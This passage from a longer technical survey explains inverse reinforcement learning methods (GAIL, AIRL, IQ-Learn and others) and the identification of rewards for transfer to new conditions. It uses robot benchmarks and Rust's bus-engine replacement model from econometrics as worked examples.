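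The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_learner / (ρ_learner + ρ_expert). If the expert takes some action in some state three times as often as the learner does, D is 1/4 and the reward is log 4 = 1.39. If the learner takes it three times as often, D is 3/4 and the reward is 0.29. The reward therefore depends on the learner as much as on the expert, and changes whenever the learner does. Once the learner copies the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 for every state-action pair, which gives a new agent no reason to prefer any action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject GAIL's discriminator as a reward for these reasons.

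Ho and Ermon's objective can also include an entropy bonus, which keeps the learner slightly short of a perfect match and so leaves a faint signal in the discriminator. But they set the bonus to zero on every task except a simple arm-reaching one.

In practice, training may never reach the point where the discriminator's signal vanishes. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a comparison of IRL methods on Arctic shipping routes, froze GAIL's discriminator after training and used it as the reward for new agents. These agents reached goals held out from training in 61.7 percent of episodes, against 8.9 percent for random moves. The frozen discriminator was therefore useful as a reward, but the result varied by 10.6 points. Agents trained on a reward from adversarial IRL did about as well on average, and their result varied by only 1.1 points. The reward a frozen discriminator gives depends on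 when training stopped, and no theorem guarantees that it will resemble the expert's reward.

### Reading a reward off a Q-function

IQ-Learn, a method published in 2021, does without a discriminator. It uses the fact that in the soft-optimal model every Q-function belongs to exactly one reward. Take any Q, compute V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)), and then

r = Q − γPV

is the only reward for which Q gives the expert's long-run values. There is no need to search for a reward and a policy separately. A single network learns Q, the softmax of Q is the policy, and one subtraction gives the reward.

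In its simplest form, the training objective is the average of this reward over the expert's state-action pairs, minus (1 − γ) times the average V at the start of a run. Along the expert's runs, the discounted terms V(s) − γV(s′) add up to the starting value, so the objective reduces to the average of Q − V. This equals the average of log π(a|s), which is the objective of behaviour cloning. The published method differs from cloning because it also penalises large rewards, and since the reward contains γPV, the penalty depends on where actions lead.

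The penalty also determines which of the rewards compatible with the demonstrations is learned. Adding a function c(s) to Q shapes the reward without changing the softmax policy, so the demonstrations provide no information about c. The learned c depends on the penalty and the network and, as with the penalty on Google's table of road corrections, is not evidence of the expert's preferences. The subtraction also uses the next states of the training environment, so unless c is constant, the shaping affects which behaviour the reward favours after a leg breaks.

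### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from its shaping

Fu and colleagues kept the contest between learner and discriminator but built the discriminator so that a reward would survive it. Their method is adversarial IRL, or AIRL. In the simplest version, the probability that a pair came from the expert is

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy, which the researchers know and can plug in, and f is a neural network. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Summed over a run, that is the total of f plus an entropy bonus, exactly what a soft-optimal agent with reward f would maximise.

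D is again 1/2 at convergence, but now this makes exp(f) equal to π(a|s), so the network f outputs log π(a|s), the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward "heavily entangled" with the environment because it scores each action by how good it was under the training dynamics.

Their remedy is to split f into two networks:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g is meant to represent the reward, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. Only g carries over to the new environment. For this to work, g must not take the action as input, because it might then learn log π without any contribution from h.

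If the expert's true reward depends only on the state, and each action has one certain outcome, then her policy satisfies log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). At convergence f equals log π, so

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible move from s to s′. Rearranging puts everything about s on one side and γ(V(s′) − h(s′)) on the other. So V − h must have the same value at all the states that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and they extend this through chains, so that states linked to a common state are linked to each other. If all states are linked, which they call decomposability, V − h is the same number everywhere. Then h equals V plus a constant, and g equals r plus a constant.

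Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. Their general theorem is that if the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy is disentangled for all dynamics. They note that decomposability holds in all their test environments, and that letting the agent stay where it is can secure it in many others. Decomposability fails if the state includes a clock, for instance, because no state leads to both a three o'clock state and a four o'clock state in one step.

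### State-only as an implicit normalisation

A small example shows where the missing information comes from. A robot moves between rooms A and B. In either room, pressing the left button takes it to A and pressing the right button takes it to B. The expert gets a reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Since both rooms offer the same onward moves, V(B) = V(A) + 1. The expert therefore prefers the right button by odds of exp(0.5 × 1), or about 1.65 to 1, and presses it 62 percent of the time.

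An analyst can recover the reward by assuming that it depends only on the state. Pressing a button then earns nothing in itself, so the expert can prefer one button only because of where it leads. The log odds of her choice, 0.5, must equal γ times the difference in value between the rooms, so the difference is 1. This determines V up to a constant, and the reward follows from V. Without the assumption, the same 62 percent could mean that she enjoys pressing the right button.

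Now suppose an engineer swaps the wires, so that the right button leads to A. An agent with the state-only reward presses the left button 62 percent of the time and still mostly reaches B. An agent with the log-policy reward keeps pressing the right button 62 percent of the time and mostly ends up in A. The log-policy reward gives every state a value of zero whatever the dynamics are, so the soft-optimal policy is still π after any change of dynamics that leaves the same actions available. Transferring this reward is therefore the same as transferring the old policy.

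The state-only assumption therefore serves as a normalisation. It picks one compatible reward, up to a constant, by requiring all actions in a state to have equal rewards. It is stronger than a condition such as μr = g, which always has exactly one solution and so can never conflict with the observed policy. The state-only assumption can conflict with the policy, as the earlier example of the machine owner shows. She keeps a good machine with odds of 4 to 1. If her reward were state-only, a worn machine would have to be worth log 4 / 0.5 = 2.77 more to her than a good one. But she keeps a worn machine with even odds, which would make the two worth the same, so no state-only reward explains both choices.

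AIRL does not detect such a case. Training would settle on some compromise, and imitation might be poorer as a result. Fu and colleagues' results on the half-cheetah seem to fit this pattern. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1839.8, about the same as the expert's 1811.2, but with a state-only reward it scored only 891.9. The standard reward for this body subtracts a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, so the reward is not state-only. On the ant, the score fell less, from 1238.6 to 1089.3.

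The leftover constant is harmless when every run lasts equally long, but it can also matter if a run ends when the robot falls over. Adding a positive constant to every step then makes staying upright more attractive, and adding a negative one can make falling over the best policy. A state-only reward determines how states compare, but not whether continuing a run is better than ending it.

### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

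Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and then training a new policy on it in another. In one test, a point in a maze had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal during reward learning, and round the right side at test time. In the other, the expert was an ant running on four legs, and the researchers shrank and disabled the test ant's two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs, measured by the true reward. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

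| What went to the new environment | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The state-action reward did no better than copying GAIL's policy, and both sent the agent along the old path, which was now blocked. This is what one would expect if training had produced a state-action reward close to log π.

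The result for the disabled ant is more mixed. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which no expert had shown it, while agents trained by the other methods failed to move forwards at all. But it scored only 41 percent as much as an ant trained on the true reward, a gap that a perfectly disentangled reward should have closed. The ant's own reward also normally includes a penalty for effort, so the shortfall may come partly from the state-only assumption and partly from imperfect training, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

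GAN-GCL did badly even with a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues say that it also performed poorly on the original tasks, because a discriminator that classifies whole runs easily overfits. Restricting the reward to states helps only if the method can learn a decent reward.

### Chance, effort and unstable training

The state-only assumption has drawn the most criticism. Geng and colleagues object that economic rewards usually depend on the action, and the same objection applies to robots whenever the reward penalises effort or wear. Fu and colleagues prove a converse to their theorem, that a reward which transfers to all dynamics must be state-only, but they assume in the proof that the true reward is state-only. If the expert's true reward penalises effort, it still transfers perfectly, and a state-only reward omits part of it.

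Their theorem can also fail when transitions are random. Suppose that each button in the two-room example takes the robot to a room at random. Either room can then follow either room, so all states are linked. Yet the expert presses both buttons equally often whatever the rooms are worth to her. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with every state-only reward, including rewards that would lead the robot to the wrong room once the buttons started working.

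The proof wrongly infers equal values from equal averages. Compatibility requires the *expected* value of V − h at the next state to be the same for every action. This makes V − h equal at all the possible next states when each action has one certain outcome, but not necessarily when outcomes are random. In general, the theorem requires that, for every non-constant function of the state, the expected next value depends on the action in at least one state.

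Many random environments meet that condition. Fu and colleagues also tried AIRL on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. Four actions give three independent comparisons per state, or 48 equations in total, to fix 15 differences between states, so a random draw will almost always meet the condition. Recovery is at risk in environments where actions have little effect on what happens next. Even there, an analyst may be able to choose other dynamics in which to watch the expert, an approach that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores.

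One reply to the criticism is to let the reward depend on the action. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns a reward r(s,a) and ties the shaping function h to empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. If h equals a state's empowerment, the recovered reward is the compatible reward under which the expert values states for the influence they give her. This choice of h is again a normalisation, and it seems hard to justify for an expert who wants to reach one specific place.

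The Arctic study offers some support for Fu and colleagues' original design. It compares a general nonlinear AIRL reward with what it calls canonical AIRL, which has the state-only g and a separate shaping term. New agents trained on g did best in its transfer tests, scoring 0.809 against 0.591 for the general version. The study concludes that reliable transfer depends mostly on how the reward is parameterised and how stable training is. For prediction, however, maximum-entropy IRL produced the most realistic complete routes, while the general version of AIRL produced routes 12 to 14 times the correct length.

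Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, say that adversarial training is often unstable because it alternates between updating the reward and the policy. Older IRL methods improved steadily, but they had to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem after each change to the reward. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to restore steady improvement without solving the full problem each time, by allowing only small, local changes to the policy. However, steadier training doesn't help to choose among rewards that are compatible with the same demonstrations.

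### New goals as well as new dynamics

Fu and colleagues moved the wall but left the goal in the same place. A robot that has to reach a new goal, or start from somewhere the expert never went, needs a reward that is correct far from the demonstrations. Adversarial methods get little information about such places, because they only train the reward to separate the expert's states from those the learner visits during training.

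BC-IRL, a method published in 2023, fits the reward so that a policy trained on it imitates the expert, rather than to separate the expert's states from the learner's. It trains a policy on the current reward, uses a cloning loss to measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and then adjusts the reward so that the next round of training will bring them closer. The paper reports more than twice the baselines' success rate in hard generalisation settings. This is good evidence that the method's rewards are useful for training, but once the trained policy matches the expert, the cloning loss can't favour one reward compatible with the expert's behaviour over another.

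Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, look for the part of a reward that several tasks share. They use states from several source tasks to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code, and learn a reward that depends only on the code. They then use this reward in a new task with a similar structure, without new demonstrations. Sharing one reward among tasks rules out some false rewards, because a shaping term that cancels in one source task will often fail to cancel in another. But the code has to keep whatever the expert cares about. If it leaves out the height of a robot's body, for example, no reward based on the code can penalise falling.

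A shared code doesn't help when the goals differ as well. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) consider cases where the expert has shown each kind of dynamics and each goal, but never this combination. A robot might have demonstrations of running fast on normal ground and slowly on slippery ground, and now have to run fast on slippery ground. The researchers train one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal. The first learns to place states with the same dynamics close together, whatever the goal, and the second does the same for states with the same goal. In a new situation, the reward is the similarity of the learner's state to the expert's average state under those dynamics, plus its similarity to the expert's average state for that goal.

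The method depends on a lot of outside information. The simulator labels the dynamics, the goal and the phase of each movement, such as standing, walking or running. The learner also receives a fifth of the states from one expert run in the new situation. Gui and colleagues compare their method with TraIRL (Gui and Doshi's shared-code method), SFM (which matches the expert's expected features without learning a reward) and PCIL (which rewards similarity to the expert). The returns in the table are fractions of the expert's, across four MuJoCo bodies. The success rates come from simulated robots that feed people, give them drinks or scratch an itch.

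| Method | New pairing of dynamics and goal | New dynamics, same goal | Assistive tasks, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 0.50–0.57 | 0.96–0.98 | 4% |
| SFM | 0.88–0.90 | – | 31% |
| PCIL | 0.88–0.92 | – | 25% |
| ConTraIRL | 0.93–0.97 | 0.97 | 62% |

Splitting dynamics from goals clearly helps within this method, since the ant's return fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when a single network handled both. But much of the success on the MuJoCo bodies seems to come from the expert states in the new situation, because SFM reached about 0.9 with no explicit reward. When Gui and colleagues gave the half-cheetah a tenth of the expert run instead of a fifth, ConTraIRL's return fell from 0.95 to 0.53. It was 0.27 with a twentieth and 0.04 with none, which was no better than the other methods. They say that transfer without expert states from the new situation is outside the scope of their work.

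ConTraIRL also trains its networks on the new situation together with the old ones. In the maze test, Fu and colleagues instead learned a reward first and then used it in an environment that had played no part in the learning. ConTraIRL's reward measures how closely behaviour resembles an expert's, without assuming anything about why the expert behaved that way. The method is therefore good for imitation in a partly new setting, but it is weak evidence that anyone has recovered a reward that transfers to new environments.

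### Does imitation need a reward at all?

When nothing changes between training and use, the obvious alternative to learning a reward is behavioural cloning. The standard argument against it is that errors compound. A cloned policy learns only from states that the expert visited, so a small mistake can take the robot to an unfamiliar state, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each of H steps, and one error ruins the rest of the run. An error at step t then loses up to H − t steps' worth of reward, and the expected loss is about εH²/2, which quadruples when the task is twice as long.

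Ho and Ermon give this as a reason to prefer methods that judge whole runs, and their experiments seem to support it. They gave each method small sets of demonstrations, each demonstration containing about 50 state-action pairs. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning worked satisfactorily on four other bodies once it had enough data, and on the reaching arm it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Cloning also needed no practice in the simulator, whereas GAIL needed about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

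Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic loss reflects a poor analysis of cloning more than a limit on what it can do. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving low probability to any action the expert took. Let n be the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and R the largest total reward in a run. If the expert is deterministic and uses the same policy at every step, the loss is at most of order

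R log|Π| / n.

The share of runs in which the clone departs from the expert at any point is at most of order log|Π|/n, where Π is the set of candidate policies and n is the number of expert runs. This bound doesn't depend on the length of a run, because a wrong policy has more chances to err in a longer run but is also easier to detect from the data. A departure can lose at most R, the maximum total reward for a run. If each step earns up to 1, then R equals the number of steps, H, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H². In tests on a MuJoCo walker and an Atari game, the loss relative to the total reward did not grow with the length of the task.

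The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. If each step has a separate policy, the extra factor of H returns. It can also return when the expert's policy is stochastic, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The stochastic case matters for IRL because a soft-optimal expert is stochastic by definition.

Foster and colleagues compare cloning with methods such as DAgger, not with reward learning. In these methods, the learner acts and the expert says what she would have done in each state it reaches. The researchers prove that querying the expert in this way can't improve on cloning without further assumptions about the policies. GAIL never queries the expert but can practise in the environment without limit, so these theorems don't settle whether it should beat cloning.

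Benchmarks also don't settle whether learning a reward improves imitation. In the *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, an open-source library of imitation methods, behavioural cloning had a mean normalised score of 0.932 across five simulated bodies, with its lowest score, 0.844, on the ant. That leaves little room for other methods to do better. Fu and colleagues found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL with 50 demonstrations each, so learning an explicit reward neither helped nor hurt much on those tasks.

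Reward learning should be most likely to have an advantage when demonstrations are scarce. *RIZE* (2025) uses only three or ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps each on four MuJoCo bodies, including the humanoid. It regularises the learned rewards towards targets that change during training, and performs better when the targets change slowly. A reward target also helps to select among rewards compatible with the demonstrations, but in a benchmark with fixed dynamics that choice can only affect how well training goes.

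The demonstrations in these benchmarks mostly come from agents trained on the simulator's reward. These agents behave consistently and get exactly the same observations as the learner. People are less consistent and often act on things that a robot's sensors don't record, so the scores may overstate how well every method would learn from human demonstrations. There is no reason to expect the overstatement to be equal across methods.

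GAIL can correct compounding errors because the learner practises in the environment, reaches states the expert would not, and learns to recover. The discriminator's output guides this practice but is not needed afterwards, so GAIL's success on the humanoid doesn't show that imitation needs a reward. In a fixed environment, whether to use cloning or GAIL depends mainly on whether it is easier to collect more demonstrations or to run more practice. An agent that must learn again under new conditions still needs a reward, which is why *Does Latent Context Help?* left cloning out of its transfer test.

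## Predicting bus engine replacement after a change in conditions

Economists mostly infer rewards to predict what people would do under untried conditions. In the best-known example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust conceded that few readers would care about Zurcher's engines for their own sake. He chose the case because it was simple enough to show the whole method and because Zurcher had had over 20 years to learn his job.

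### Zurcher's records

Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of every repair. When a part fails on a bus with low mileage, it makes sense to repair only that part. On a bus with high mileage, other parts will probably fail soon too, so it may be better to replace the engine with one rebuilt in the company's workshop. Zurcher considered rebuilt engines at least as good as new ones.

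The records contain 124 replacements. On average, they came after 216,000 miles and a little under six years, but the mileage ranged from just over 80,000 to nearly 390,000. Replacing engines at a fixed mileage can't produce such a spread, so the model has to allow for factors that Zurcher saw and Rust didn't.

Rust estimated his model on the 104 newest buses, for which he also had the cost of replacing an engine. A replacement cost $9,499 for the most recent models and $7,513 for buses bought in 1975. Zurcher replaced the engines in the recent models 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though they cost about a quarter more. Rust concluded that the running costs of these models presumably rose faster with mileage. He had no records of running costs and inferred them from Zurcher's replacement decisions.

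### A cost function inferred from decisions

In Rust's model, the state x is the mileage since the last replacement, and each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping it costs c(x), which covers maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus the expected cost of a breakdown, including the goodwill of stranded passengers. Rust had no data on breakdowns either, so he could estimate only the total. Replacing the engine costs a fixed amount, RC, and sets the mileage back to zero. The rewards are therefore

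r(x, keep) = −c(x) and r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0).

The normalisation keeps the replacement cost, RC, the same at every mileage. Setting c(0) = 0 then fixes the overall level of the rewards, which doesn't affect any decision. This makes replacing the engine an anchor action with a constant reward. A constant RC is reasonable if the workshop does much the same job each time, but it would be false if an engine with 300,000 miles needed more new parts than one with 100,000. Rust's cost figures are averages for groups of buses, so they can't show whether the replacement cost varies with mileage.

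Rust estimated the costs with an algorithm that has two loops. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for a trial set of costs, which gives the probability of a replacement at each mileage. The outer loop adjusts the costs until Zurcher's recorded decisions are as likely as possible. The estimated costs are in units of the unexplained variation in Zurcher's choices, and Rust used the replacement bills to convert them into dollars.

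One of Rust's main findings was that Zurcher planned ahead. Rust compared a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with a factor of 0, under which Zurcher would care only about the current month, and wrote that the data "clearly reject" the second. But Ferrall (2021) points out in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* that the p-value was 0.053, and he obtained 0.078 after correcting errors in the original analysis. According to the paper's replication files, Rust's 12 sets of estimates changed only modestly and the p-values were essentially the same. Even in the original analysis, the evidence that Zurcher planned ahead was not overwhelming.

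It also depends on the shape of the cost function. With a discount factor of 0, the log odds of keeping an engine are RC − c(x), so a cost function that can take any shape will fit any pattern of replacements. A short-sighted Zurcher with unusual costs could therefore leave the same records as a far-sighted one with ordinary costs. Rust could tell them apart only because he restricted the costs to a few simple formulas.

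### A higher price for replacements

After estimating the costs, Rust derived a demand curve for engine replacement by adding up the predicted decisions for individual buses at different prices. A price rise changes the payoffs but not the dynamics, since an engine wears out at the same rate whatever its price.

Predictions of this kind need no normalisation. Suppose a price rise lowers the reward for replacing an engine by a known amount d. Two rewards that differed by a shaping term before the price rise still differ by the same term afterwards, because d is subtracted from both. Under the old dynamics, a shaping term does not change any decision, so every compatible reward gives the same prediction. Economists call such a prediction identified.

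The owner of the two-state machine keeps a good machine 80 percent of the time and a worn one half the time. If a price rise makes replacing worth 1 less in either condition, solving the soft Bellman equation again with the log-policy reward gives a probability of keeping of 0.91 for a good machine and 0.71 for a worn one. The reward that sets replacing to 0 and the one that sets keeping to 0 give exactly the same probabilities. Under all three rewards, the price rise lowers the owner's expected value by 0.47 when the machine is good.

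But this guarantee is for a price rise of one reward unit. Predicting the effect of a rise in dollars requires knowing how many dollars a unit is worth. Suppose replacing a machine costs the owner $8,000 in either condition and a good machine costs nothing to run. Keeping a good machine is then worth 1.84 units more than replacing it, so $8,000 corresponds to 1.84 units and an $800 increase to 0.18. A different normalisation would convert $8,000 to a different number of units and so change the predicted response to the same $800 increase. Rust's demand curve in dollars therefore depends on his normalisation.

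A percentage price rise has the same problem. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, illustrate it with firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. To estimate such a model, researchers have to assume a value for one of the fixed costs, the entry costs or the scrap value (what a firm recovers when it leaves), and they usually choose zero.

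If researchers wrongly set fixed costs to zero, staying in business looks very profitable. The estimated entry costs must then be high to explain why more firms didn't enter, and the estimated scrap values must be high to explain why so many left. A subsidy that pays a given percentage of these inflated entry costs is too large, so the model predicts that firms will enter and exit far more often than they actually would. If researchers instead set the scrap value to zero, entering looks less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry costs must be low or even negative. The predicted effect of the subsidy can then have the wrong sign.

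Economists hope such models can show whether a policy would make people better off, as in the Danish car study. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues (2022) found Denmark could make most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by cutting its tax on new cars and raising its fuel tax. A model that only summarised past behaviour could not have shown that citizens would be better off, because it would contain no measure of how well off anyone is. However, the guarantee for known payoff changes doesn't directly cover this study. A lower tax on new cars also changes the price of used ones, so the researchers had to compute the change in payoffs from the model itself.

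### A machine that no longer wears out

Now suppose the manufacturer improves the machine, so that a good one stays good if the owner keeps it. A worn machine still stays worn if she keeps it, and replacing a machine still gives her a good one. Her preferences haven't changed. Will she keep her machines more often or less?

The first prediction uses the reward that sets replacing to 0. A good machine now stays good whatever she does, so her choice between keeping and replacing it depends only on the immediate rewards. Keeping it is worth 1.844 more than replacing it, so the odds of keeping it are exp(1.844) = 6.32 to 1, a probability of 0.86. The value of a good machine rises from 3.22 to 3.98, which makes replacing a worn one more attractive, and the probability of keeping a worn one falls to 0.44.

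With the reward function that assigns 0 to keeping, the owner keeps a good machine with odds of exp(1.151) = 3.16 to 1, a probability of 0.76. The value of a good machine falls from 0.92 to 0.55, so the owner has less reason to replace a worn one and keeps it with probability 0.53.

Both rewards fit the old behaviour perfectly, but their predictions lie on opposite sides of the observed 0.8 and 0.5, so they disagree even on the direction of the change. This is because keeping a good machine used to lead to wear, and each reward values wear differently. Under the first, a good machine was worth 0.92 more than a worn one, so wear reduced the value of keeping by half of that, 0.46, which the improvement restores. Under the second, a worn machine was worth more than a good one, so wear made keeping more attractive, and the improvement removes that benefit.

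As with the robot's swapped buttons, transferring the log-policy reward amounts to cloning the old policy, so the predicted probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.5.

van der Laan and colleagues include among the quantities that their statistical methods can estimate the value of an agent that maximises log π in an environment with new, known dynamics. If the agent has the same actions and the same randomness as the expert, this is just the value of the old policy in the new environment, measured by the log-policy reward. It says nothing about how the expert would adapt.

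### How much of the reward is missing

We can write down everything that the owner's behaviour leaves open. Let x be the reward for replacing a good machine and y the reward for replacing a worn one. The observed probabilities then fix the other two rewards:

keeping a good machine = 1.84 + 1.5x − 0.5y

keeping a worn machine = 0.46 + 0.5x + 0.5y

Setting x = y = 0 gives the first normalised reward, and x = −1.15 with y = 0.24 gives the second. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use the general version of these equations. Choose a reference action J, and write r_a for the list of rewards for action a in all the states and P_a for its table of transition probabilities. In the soft-optimal model,

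r_a = A_a r_J + log π_a − A_a log π_J, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. To derive this, solve the formula r_J = log π_J + (I − γP_J)v for the unknown values v, and put them into the same formula for r_a. The reference rewards r_J are the free numbers, one per state. A prediction is identified if it stays the same when r_J varies.

For the improved machine, subtracting x from the first equation gives the new log odds of keeping a good machine, 1.84 + 0.5(x − y). The prediction depends only on x − y, the difference between the reward for replacing a good machine and the reward for replacing a worn one. If replacing a machine costs the same whether it is good or worn, as Rust assumed for engines, the predicted probability of keeping a good machine is 0.86. This probability rises above 0.8 unless replacing a worn machine is worth at least 0.92 more than replacing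 a good one. An analyst who knows something about machines could probably rule that out, and so predict the direction of the change without knowing any reward exactly.

Partial identification replaces a single assumed value with a range. If the analyst is sure only that x and y differ by no more than 0.5, the predicted probability lies between 0.83 and 0.89. A range is less convenient than a single number, but it better reflects what the analyst knows when the normalisation is a guess. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods of this kind in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, because behaviour determines only a narrow set of counterfactual predictions exactly.

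Resale prices could also settle the question, because the two predictions differ over whether a good machine is worth more to its owner than a worn one. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues do something similar with American farmland. In a model by Scott (2013), landowners choose each year whether to plant crops and pay a cost when they switch the use of a field. Scott had set some of the switching costs to zero because he lacked better information. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors treated the resale price of land as a measure of its long-run value to the owner, estimated the switching costs without imposing Scott's zeros, and statistically rejected his restrictions. Their test needs its own assumptions about the land market, but it uses price data to help choose between restrictions that the landowners' behaviour cannot distinguish.

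The false zeros did not affect the predicted long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, which was the same in both versions of the model. They did affect the predicted responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. These differed between the two versions, and some went in opposite directions. The false zeros would not have affected predictions for a rise of a known amount, so the size of this rise presumably depended on costs that the model had to estimate.

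### Which predictions survive any normalisation

The following table shows predictions for four changes to the machine. Each cell gives the probability of keeping a good machine, followed by the probability of keeping a worn one.

| Change | Log-policy reward | Replacing worth 0 | Keeping worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worth 1 less | 0.91, 0.71 | 0.91, 0.71 | 0.91, 0.71 |
| Owner may not replace a good machine | 1, 0.52 | 1, 0.52 | 1, 0.52 |
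| Reward for replacing halved | 0.64, 0.41 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.51 |
| Keeping no longer wears out a good machine | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.44 | 0.76, 0.53 |

**Changed payoffs.** Adding a known amount to the reward is safe, even if the amount varies by state. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, Aguirregabiria proved this in 2010 for choices between two actions over a limited period. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and Norets and Tang (2014) extended the result to problems without an end date, and Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) extended it to more than two actions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that any other change to payoffs is safe only under restrictive conditions, which a researcher has to check against the transition probabilities. Halving a reward fails in the example because the halved shaping term no longer matches the value it was meant to offset. Giving one group of people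 the payoffs of another, such as by assuming that young workers have old workers' preferences, also fails except in special cases.

Removing an action is safe, as with a closed road in Google Maps, as long as the remaining actions lead where they led before. If the removal also eliminates some states, the transitions among the remaining states must meet a further condition. Adding an action is harder, because there is no record of the expert accepting or refusing it. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors show that it is possible if the new action's payoffs are a weighted average of the payoffs of existing actions.

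Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, showed that behaviour under new transition probabilities is generally not identified. If payoffs stay the same, it is identified exactly when the new transitions leave each matrix A_a unchanged. This is because any two compatible rewards differ by a shaping term for the old dynamics, and they predict the same behaviour under the new dynamics only if that term is also a shaping term there. For the machine, the improvement changes the first row of A for keeping from (1.5, −0.5) to (1, 0), so the condition fails. The same test applies if the discount factor changes.

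Applied researchers nevertheless often predict responses to new dynamics, such as how firms would behave in a more volatile market. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors find that most of the published examples are identified once one accepts the formulas the researchers imposed on payoffs. The same is true of Rust's model of Zurcher's engine replacements. If the company moved its buses to quieter routes and mileage built up more slowly, the model would yield a definite prediction, but it would be right only if the cost of replacing an engine doesn't vary with mileage.

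Norets and Tang also dropped the assumption that the analyst knows the distribution of the unobserved shocks, and they then obtained ranges instead of some exact answers. The other results here assume a known distribution, which is the Gumbel distribution in the soft-optimal model.

### Predicting who gains

Policy makers usually also want to know who would be better off. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors prove that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare. For example, suppose someone swaps the owner's worn machine for a good one overnight and nothing else changes. Her policy stays the same, so we know exactly how she will behave. But the swap is worth 0.92 to her if we assume replacing is worth 0, and −0.47 if we assume keeping is worth 0, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether the swap makes her better off.

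For the improved machine, observed choices identify neither behaviour nor welfare. The improvement makes the owner of a good machine better off by 0.76 if the reward for replacing is set to 0, but worse off by 0.37 if the reward for keeping is set to 0 instead.

### Confidence intervals without a cost formula

Rust could compute standard errors because he had reduced Zurcher's costs to a few parameters, but they are valid only if his formula for the costs is right. Flexible methods such as neural networks don't assume such a formula, but they usually give no valid measure of uncertainty. Van der Laan and colleagues provide a valid measure for predictions that depend smoothly on the expert's policy and the dynamics.

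The obvious approach is to estimate the policy with a classifier, use its logarithm as the reward, and compute the value of whatever policy η is of interest. But a flexible classifier smooths the data, which introduces a bias that can shrink too slowly for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid. The researchers therefore add a correction for each recorded step from s to s′. For the value of a fixed policy η, the average correction is the average of

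ρ(s) × [w × (log π̂(a|s) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)) + w − 1], where w = η(a|s)/π̂(a|s).

Here π̂ is the estimated expert policy, V and Q are the estimated values of following η, and ρ(s) measures how much more often state s occurs under η than in the data. The part in round brackets is how much the recorded step violates the Bellman equation, and it corrects errors in the estimated values. The part w − 1 corrects the unobserved reward, which the analyst had to estimate.

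To see how the second part works, suppose the classifier estimates the probability of keeping a good machine as 0.75 when it is 0.8, and η always keeps. The estimated reward, log 0.75, is then too low by 0.065. In the data, w equals 1/0.75 when the owner keeps the machine, which happens 80 percent of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average of w − 1 is therefore 0.8/0.75 − 1 = 0.067, which cancels almost all of the error. The remaining 0.002 is on the order of the square of the original error.

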